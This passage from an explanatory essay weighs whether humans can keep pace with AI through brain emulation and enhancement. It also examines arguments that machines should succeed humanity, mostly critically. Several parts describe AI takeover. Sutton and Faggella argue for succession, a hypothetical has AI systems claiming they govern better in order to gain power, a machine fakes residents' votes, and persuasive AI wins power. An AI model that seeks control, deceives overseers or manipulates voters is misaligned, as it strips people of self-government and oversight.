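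Researchers could estimate those properties by recording the activity of every neuron in a living brain, but they have never done this for any animal. The best worm recordings cover about half the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that mapping large brains will become feasible long before recording them does, so researchers will need to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, or which biological details an emulation can leave out. Most models omit the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

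Learning may be the hardest part of the brain to emulate. Most existing brain models keep the strength of their connections fixed, so they can't form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) points out that drugs, sleep and stress can all change how people learn. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might start out like the original person and drift away, or be "effectively drunk or insane". Anyone relying on an emulation to do a person's job would need to know that it didn't have these faults.

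Computing power is less of an obstacle to brain emulation than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. But they based the wiring on a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a convincing fly or zebrafish emulation could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human one could be 20 to 50 years too early. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't preserve any particular person. It might help medical research, but nobody could use it to stay in charge.

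### Cyborg horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses that someone might have built in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A horse with enough machinery could in principle match a racing car, but nobody could have built one before cars were common, even by starting twenty years early.

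The timetables support the analogy, though it doesn't prove that human enhancement will lose to AI. AI companies can test a change to a model in days and copy it immediately, while researchers who change an embryo must wait for a child to grow up. Knowledge about the brain can also help AI developers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if scientists partly worked out how brains store knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery before biologists could. Shulman similarly argues that someone could copy the brain's methods into an AI system without emulating any particular person.

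The analogy is less helpful on who stays in charge, because people still decide how fast AI companies may go, whereas horses had no say in whether people built cars or where they drove them. A slower party can sometimes direct a faster one, so enhancement could help people without making them competitive with AI.

Carl Shulman, who studied embryo selection with Bostrom, expects it to help mostly in this way. He thinks existing methods could let people "keep up" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work, for no more than a few weeks or months. After that, the AI in any human-machine partnership would do almost all the work. Enhanced researchers might still make better early decisions, such as how to give the first such systems safe aims. He also suggests that brain interfaces might let American and Chinese leaders prove they were being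 truthful about an AI treaty. This would help people slow AI down without making anyone cleverer, but it would require reading intentions far more reliably than any current implant can.

Shulman thinks advanced AI could quickly develop brain emulation, but emulations would then arrive after the AI systems they need to compete with. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulation would take at least about a year after AGI, because researchers would still have to prepare tissue, run thousands of microscopes and test the method on animals. Each emulation might then need 20,000 processors, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 an hour each. Even if it ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled employee.

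These cost estimates are rough. Claude, working with the author, wrote most of the appendices behind the calculations. Better chips or simpler models of neurons could make emulations far cheaper, but they would probably make AI cheaper too. An emulation would therefore be worth paying for mainly when someone needed the judgement of a particular person, who would cost less to hire if still alive.

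### Fifteen years against six

The software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued the opposite in *We have to Upgrade* (2023), the post that prompted Shulman's comment. He thought AGI was inevitable, that people as they are now would lose control soon after it arrived, and that a machine much cleverer than its makers probably wouldn't keep caring about what they wanted. Even if people kept control, he worried that the worst of them would use AI to do more harm. He concluded that humanity had no good future unless people became superintelligent themselves.

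By his own estimates, the upgrades would come too late. He thought it would take about 15 years to upgrade people and that they would lose control in about six, both with wide margins of error. Counting from March 2023, people would lose control in about 2029 and get their upgrade in about 2038. He wanted to close the nine-year gap by putting more money, people and AI into brain research and by slowing AI down. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, would close about 1 per cent of the gap.

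Some readers thought even 15 years was far too optimistic. One replied that even if scientists already had a reliable way to make chimpanzees much smarter, adapting it to people and testing it would take about 15 years. Another had left a neuroscience doctorate after concluding that AI would arrive first. He thought humanity needed to delay AI by about 20 years, and that extra effort would do more to lengthen the delay than to speed up the research.

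McCaleb's argument gives people a reason to want enhancement but doesn't show that it is possible. His conclusion also depends on the claim that unenhanced people can't stay in control. If they can stay in control for even a decade or two, enhancement becomes one useful project among several. Otherwise, it would probably come too late to help them.

A more modest hope is that a few extraordinarily able people would be enough. They wouldn't have to match AI at everything if they could work out how to make it safe, or persuade governments to pause it. Some supporters of brain implants imagine people at least three standard deviations beyond today's most capable. If the most capable are one in a million, and ability follows a bell curve, such a person would be about one in 200 trillion. Nearly 2,000 times fewer people than that have ever lived, so there is no example to show what such a person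 could do. Someone persuasive enough to talk every government into a pause could also talk them into something much worse.

### Could a halt buy enough time?

Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing people alongside a halt to AI research, not instead of one. Cleverer people might then solve problems that today's researchers can't, without having to advance faster than AI. OpenAI's suggestion that limits on AI could rise as people become more capable gives enhancement a similar role.

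A halt would have to last, though. If it had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving the 20 years that a selected embryo needs to grow up, and a 95 per cent chance of surviving the one year in which researchers might build an emulation with the help of AGI. The one-year estimate assumes they already have AGI. A halt that began before AGI would be safer in other ways, but emulation would then follow a timeline closer to Schons's, which runs to the late 2040s at best.

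*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that a possible halt to AI development is the strongest reason to invest in emulation, but still a weak one. It estimates about a 1 per cent chance that the world would coordinate on a halt and that emulations would also be useful. It also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by less than two weeks, since advanced AI would soon redo most of the work. Both numbers are guesses. Someone who thinks a long halt is likely should value research on enhancement much more, including slow methods such as embryo selection.

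A long halt would also give people time to use simpler methods. A 2013 review by Bougma and colleagues found that young children short of iodine scored 7 to 10 IQ points lower than those who had enough. Iodised salt prevents the deficiency for a few cents a person each year. It can't raise anyone above the normal human range, but it does more for the children it helps than embryo selection does now.

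### Has humanity kept up if only some people have?

Enhancement that reached only a few people might keep some humans in charge while most people lost their influence. The technology analyst R. Ray Wang (2026), in an essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, expects the rich to get smarter and stronger through modifications while other classes become far less able to compete. The British magazine Prospect raises the same worry about embryo selection, and notes that the technology and a market for it already exist.

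Embryo selection's gain of three or four points gives a child much less of an advantage than having rich parents. Larger gains could add up over generations if enhanced children earned more, married one another and bought better enhancement for their own children. Governments could pay for everyone to have access to enhancement, as some already pay for IVF. But the first users would still have a lead, and with embryo selection that lead would last for decades, because it can't help people who are already born.

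Suppose only ten enhanced residents of the town can understand its budget. The others may be better off relying on them than on an AI system, because the ten live there and would suffer from a flood too. But the ten might also prefer low taxes to a village school, and if the others can't check their advice, they are in the same position as they were with the AI system. Emulation would make this worse. If a wealthy resident ran a thousand copies of herself and each could vote, she could outvote the town, but if none could, a thousand people who remembered living there would have no say.

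People might also enhance themselves or their children without really wanting to. If one lawyer takes a drug that lets her work longer, her colleagues may take it to keep their jobs, and then none of them has an advantage. Parents might feel the same pressure when other parents select embryos. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2019 that each improvement in gene editing would make children with earlier edits obsolete. A child with the best edits of 2035 would compete for jobs with younger people who had the better edits of 2040, and couldn't update her own.

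Wang thinks people have a right to be "purely human without mods". A law could protect unmodified people from employers who demand an implant or a drug, and it could guarantee them an equal vote. But it wouldn't stop their influence from shrinking as others became better at using the same rights. A town could also require enhanced officials to explain the budget in terms that an unmodified resident could check. Explaining it would take time, so the officials would soon have a reason to stop, just as the software team had a reason to drop its human reviewer.

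## Does it matter whether humanity stays central or takes part?

Enhanced officials who stopped explaining the budget might still run the town very well. Residents with good schools, low taxes and no queue at the clinic could reasonably ask what they had lost. Some writers think humanity as a whole could step aside without much regret, and a few look forward to succession, in which machines take over from humanity as the main shapers of the future.

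### Who wants machines to take over?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known early form in *Mind Children* (1988). He described a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Human culture has always depended on human bodies, but Moravec thought machines could pass it on without human help once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. He also expected the machines to become conscious.

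A decade later he went further. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a web page for his book *Robot*, he calls such machines "ourselves in more potent form" and says that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". People could first have a comfortable retirement, with "tame" superintelligences looking after them for a while. Moravec thought technological change had already stretched human adaptability to its limit, since schooling can take up half a working lifetime. If machines did the work, people could stop trying to keep pace and go back to something like village life.

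Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for studying how machines learn from trial and error. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted Moravec's advice to bow out and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. He has also questioned whether AI systems' goals must always match people's, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* In a 2025 interview with Patel, he described designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Living things, he said, copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these machines as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear.

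Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, wants developers to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. The page for *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, mentions posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". Faggella held a symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could simply be a tool for people. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of the article, reports that Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

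Nobody seems to have counted how many AI developers agree with Faggella. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarises, the journalist Jasmine Sun found belief in a worthy successor among people building AI in San Francisco. She also found optimism about humanity's future and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass".

### Could machines have lives worth living?

The case for succession usually combines three claims: that machines could have lives of value, that greater ability gives a being a greater right to rule, and that succession is inevitable. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

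If machines could be happy, curious or fond of one another, a future with them but without people would still have something of value in it. It would also be wrong to torture such machines or delete them for fun. But none of this means that they should be in charge, because a being can matter morally, as cows do, without having a right to govern.

It also doesn't give people a duty to create such machines. A couple who decide against having children don't wrong the children they might have had. Similarly, people who worry that a superior being's needs would outweigh their own can avoid the problem by not building one.

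Machines may never feel anything. They could then run factories, write symphonies and settle other planets with nobody there to enjoy any of it. Faggella acknowledges this danger, and consciousness is one of the traits he would require of a worthy successor. But no reliable test for machine consciousness exists, so people could hand over the future to machines without ever finding out whether they were conscious.

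Calling machines our children doesn't remove the difficulty. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human too, yet people would be alarmed to learn that their descendants would be Nazis. Parents don't usually have to give up their home when a child becomes stronger or cleverer than they are. And if people choose whether to feel kinship with machines, as Sutton suggests, that kinship can't give them a reason to step aside.

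### Do abler beings have a better claim to rule?

A successionist who argues that people should hand over control has to assume something like the claim that ability confers authority. The philosopher David Estlund rejected this inference in *Democratic Authority* (2008) and called it the "expert/boss fallacy". An economist may know better than the voters what a tax will do, but that doesn't give her authority over them. Being morally better doesn't do much to confer authority either, since a saint has no right to rearrange her neighbour's house.

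Rulers have used the claim before. John Stuart Mill defended individual liberty, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and trusted it to judge who counted as barbarians and whether they were improving.

Sutton has a different argument, which doesn't rely on superior ability. He told Patel that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and that humanity's record is "pretty bad". Most people do have little influence on their own, but a million voters can remove a government together, and they would lose that power if machines took over. A poor record may be a reason to change who governs, but it doesn't show who should govern next. Patel gave the example of a Russian in the 1900s who rightly thought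 the tsar was governing badly but would still have wanted to know what the revolutionaries planned.

### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton thinks power will pass from humans to AI, and gives four reasons. No organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, so nobody can impose a single plan. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

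The first and last reasons are the weakest. Countries without a common government have sometimes agreed to give things up. For example, every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though those chemicals were far less valuable than AI. Intelligence explains why people dominate chimpanzees, but it doesn't reliably predict who holds power within a society. Physicists, for example, rarely become presidents. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because he counts a takeover by "augmented humans" as succession.

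"Over time" makes a big difference too. Suppose machines have a 1 per cent chance of taking over each year. The chance that they do so within $n$ years is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

which is about 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over five centuries. On these numbers succession is almost certain eventually, though a person born today might well not see it. But if people learned to control machines better, so that the yearly risk fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of succession would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long they waited. The argument that it must happen assumes that people won't keep getting better at preventing it.

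Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't make it good or give people a reason to hurry it along. People go to the doctor even though they will eventually die. Certainty would give people a reason to prepare, and perhaps to influence what kind of machines took over, which is roughly what Faggella wants to do.

### Which side are you on?

Sutton invites people to set aside their human perspective and "take the point of view of the universe". Bernard Williams thought there was no such point of view. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006, he argues that human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, but are important to one another. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how rational the victims are.

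Critics call this preference "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams argued that when racists had to defend themselves, they usually made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support.

Williams tested the idea with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies, and who have found that such societies do need to be run. They would painlessly remove human prejudices, along with any human culture that got in the way. He asked whether people should join them on principle, and not just because resistance would fail. Then he supposed that these fair-minded, far-sighted aliens decided that people could never be reformed, and that this part of the universe would never improve until humanity was gone. Someone who regards loyalty to humanity as a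 prejudice would find it hard to object, because the objection might itself be a prejudice. Williams wrote that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes a reply from the philosopher Peter Singer, whose views were one of Williams's main targets. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were no alternative, he said, people should overcome their tribal instinct and take "the side that does what is right".

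Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, also thinks that species membership is arbitrary and that what matters is being a person, with capacities such as self-awareness and reason. He imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects most people would hardly care. Grau replies that this shows only that chemistry doesn't matter, since people would go on thinking of their silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense. That is a fair defence of Williams, but if the everyday idea of humanity can include silicon neighbours, it might one day include machines that have lived among people for generations. Loyalty to humanity would then include loyalty to those machines.

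Savulescu concluded that people might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. He still thought self-interest could make it rational for someone to resist the aliens in Williams's thought experiment. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right.

Savulescu later helped work out a compromise. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change who is in the burning building. If one room holds a permanently unconscious human and the other a friendly alien who is a person, they think you should save the alien. But if both are persons, you may be allowed to choose the human, because humans share a long history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. They consider this a very weak reason and aren't certain it is a reason at all.

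If they are right, loyalty to humanity works as a tie-breaker. It couldn't justify enslaving machines that were persons, but it might justify people keeping a share of power that the machines had an equal claim to. Williams also mentions that two very different species might agree to leave each other alone.

His story also stipulates that the aliens are wise and kind, which nobody could take for granted with a real machine. Suppose one advanced AI system in a hundred would govern better than people and says so, and one in ten of the others makes the same claim because it is mistaken or wants power. Out of a thousand systems, 10 would make the claim truthfully and 99 falsely, so it would be true about 9 per cent of the time. Singer could accept this and still resist almost any machine that asked to take over.

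### Can people refuse better government?

People can also refuse the aliens without any loyalty to the human species, because they have a claim to govern their own lives even when someone else would do it better. A man's sister may warn him against a bad marriage, but she may not choose his wife, even if she would choose well.

Groups make the same claim. In 1905 Henry Campbell-Bannerman, soon to be British prime minister, said that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, preferred self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity. Neither argued that self-government would necessarily be more competent. Their claim doesn't depend on species, so it would apply whether cleverer aliens governed humans or the reverse.

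One objection is that parents rightly overrule young children, and that people may be like children compared with a superintelligence. But parents don't get their authority simply from being cleverer. They have it because a young child can't yet understand what she is choosing. An adult who can understand her choices keeps the right to make them, even if someone else is far more intelligent. This treats competence as a threshold. If the right to choose instead grew with competence, we would have to rank people against one another as well as against machines. Savulescu accepts something close to this. Grau quotes him as saying that on his view smarter people have more of a right to live.

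Harm to others is a better objection to self-government. People who govern themselves badly can start wars, ruin the climate and neglect their children. If human control of nuclear weapons put everyone in serious danger, a much safer controller might have a good case for taking the weapons away. That case would not extend to decisions that endanger no one, such as a town's library hours.

The claim also may not be enough to keep humans central. It covers humans' own affairs, and a civilisation that included machines would not be theirs alone. If the machines were persons, they would have the same claim. With ten machine citizens for every human and one vote each, humans would have about 9 per cent of the vote and could lose every election.

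Small groups can govern themselves inside larger ones. Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands, has about 30,000 of Finland's 5.6 million people, so its voters have almost no influence on who governs Finland. But Åland's own parliament controls its schools, health care and policing, and the Finnish parliament can't change this without Åland's consent. A similar guarantee could satisfy people's claim to self-government while machines decided most other things. People would take part in civilisation as a whole but be central only in their own part of it. They would also depend on the machines to respect the guarantee, and the machines would be able to outthink them, an advantage Finland doesn't have over Åland.

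### What would be missing from a comfortable life?

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Someone could feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend when she was doing neither. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

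People may also be reluctant to plug into an experience machine because they prefer the life they already know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose that they had been in such a machine all along. When he gave them no details about their real lives, 46 per cent said they would stay connected. The samples were small, but the result suggests that wanting contact with reality isn't the only reason people refuse to plug in.

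People who benefit from AI would have real friends, concerts and clinics, unlike someone in Nozick's tank. Another of his inventions, the "result machine", fits their situation better. It would bring about in the world whatever a person could have brought about herself. The novel and the hospital would exist, but she wouldn't have had to do anything. Such machines disturbed Nozick because of "their living of our lives for us".

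In 2021, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm called part of this loss an "achievement gap". People deserve more credit for a result the more they did to cause it and the more effort and skill it took. Suppose one chemist spends six years finding an antibiotic, and another gets an equally good one in a few hours by typing a request to an AI. Patients benefit equally from both drugs, but the second chemist has very little to be proud of.

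The patients shouldn't have to wait six years so that a chemist can feel proud. The gap is a downside of automation, but often one worth accepting. People can also deserve credit for choosing well, as film producers and architects do. OpenAI's researchers may still achieve a lot by deciding what their agents should study. But if the system also suggests what to study, and its suggestions are better than theirs, the researchers lose that source of credit too.

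### Are games enough?

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people with nothing left to do would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could more easily drop the ball into the hole by hand, but they agree to use clubs because they want the activity that the obstacle makes possible.

In Suits's utopia, machines do all the work and people can have whatever they want immediately. One man misses building houses, so he builds them. Because he could have a house without building it, his carpentry has become a kind of game. Someone who wants to solve a scientific problem can also make it a game by not looking up the answer. Games can fill the achievement gap because winning one may take years of effort and skill.

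People keep playing games after machines surpass them. Chess is more popular now than when Deep Blue won, and people still run marathons even though cars are faster. But most chess players also have jobs and families, so their example doesn't show that a life of nothing but games would satisfy anyone. Suits had doubts about this himself, and his book ends with a vision in which some of the utopians come to believe that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games.

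Games also leave people as beneficiaries, because nothing important outside the game depends on who wins. This lets players take risks they would never take when running a hospital, which is part of the appeal, but it also means that even a world champion has no influence over how other people live.

### Would anyone still need you?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom argues that very advanced technology could take the point out of leisure as well as replace jobs. A man who runs to stay healthy could take a pill with the same effect, and a mother who reads to her son to help him learn might find that a robot does it better.

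Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial purposes, as Suits's players do. Their ties to other people and to traditions can also give them purposes they didn't make up. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, only you can fulfill her wish, even if a machine has a better voice.

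This seems a stronger answer than games, because the result matters to someone else. It also matches what people say about their lives. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries and territories what made life meaningful. A median of 38 per cent mentioned family and 25 per cent mentioned work. Most people who find meaning in their families have never noticeably affected the direction of civilisation, and they don't seem to regard their lives as empty. Sutton similarly suggests that people concentrate on their own goals and families rather than on the whole future.

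But relationships can supply purpose only while people keep wanting each other. If someone's friend came to prefer a machine's singing or company, that purpose would disappear. Families also need some control over their surroundings. A mother whose choices matter enormously to her son can't protect him from a flood if she has no say in decisions about the flood barrier.

Self-rule gives people a say in decisions that bind their whole community, which neither games nor friendships can. When a town votes on its own school, the losers have to live with the result, so residents have good reason to argue about the vote and to learn some accounting for it. But residents may choose badly, so self-rule is easier to defend for choices between priorities, such as whether to favor growth or farmland, than for medical diagnoses.

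### Is it still participation if machines allow it for people's own good?

A machine that could run everything might leave some decisions to people because deciding is good for them. Making those decisions would still count as participation, whatever the machine's motive. If residents vote to keep the village school open and it stays open as a result, their choice has changed something important.

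But a machine with that motive might fake the residents' involvement. In 2004 the New York Times reported that the city had disconnected more than 2,500 of its 3,250 pedestrian crossing buttons from the traffic signals, although people still pressed them. Similarly, a town's machine could hold votes and carry out its own plan whatever the results. The residents might feel just as involved, at least until one of them noticed that the budgets didn't match the votes.

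The machine could also behave like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, letting people steer until they make a serious mistake. People would still take part within limits, but how much that was worth would depend on who set the limits and whether people could change them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. By that standard, people who decide only with the machine's permission have influence but could lose it whenever the machine chose. A legal guarantee like Åland's would be better, provided the machine couldn't repeal it.

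Even a genuine vote can lose its value if it is held only to do the voters good. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, argued in the 1980s that the personal benefits of taking part in politics, such as learning and self-respect, are by-products of trying to settle something that matters. If the residents knew that the machine had picked a question for them because either answer would do, few of them would read the papers before the meeting. They would get the benefits only if the machine gave them decisions that needed making.

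### What does the public want?

Polls suggest that most people don't share Faggella's hopes. These three are from 2025:

| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing the development of AI "smarter than" humans | 60% in favour |
| Pew Research Center, June | 5,023 American adults | Wanting more control over how AI is used in their own lives | About 60% wanted more |
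| Future of Life Institute, September to October | 2,000 American adults | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for limits on AI, which may have affected what they asked. The institute's 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under human control and people who never want it. Someone who tells Pew that she wants more control may be thinking about her phone rather than the future of humanity.

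Americans also seem most willing to give up decisions that have a correct answer. In the same Pew survey, 73 per cent said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66 per cent said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. Most were happy for it to help forecast the weather.

None of the three polls covered Williams's question of whether people would still want to decide if someone else would decide better. A 2021 survey came closer. IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, and 51 per cent of the Europeans approved. They may have been thinking more about their politicians than about algorithms, and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Still, opposition to superhuman AI can exist alongside impatience with human government in the same country, and perhaps in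 the same voter.

These attitudes matter to the case for succession because Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". On present evidence, most people would not choose succession. They could change their minds as they got used to AI, and a free change of mind would meet Sutton's condition. But AI systems will probably write many of the arguments that voters hear about succession, and GPT-4 could already out-argue people when it knew a few facts about them. If a successor gained power through such persuasion, it would be hard to say that people had chosen it.
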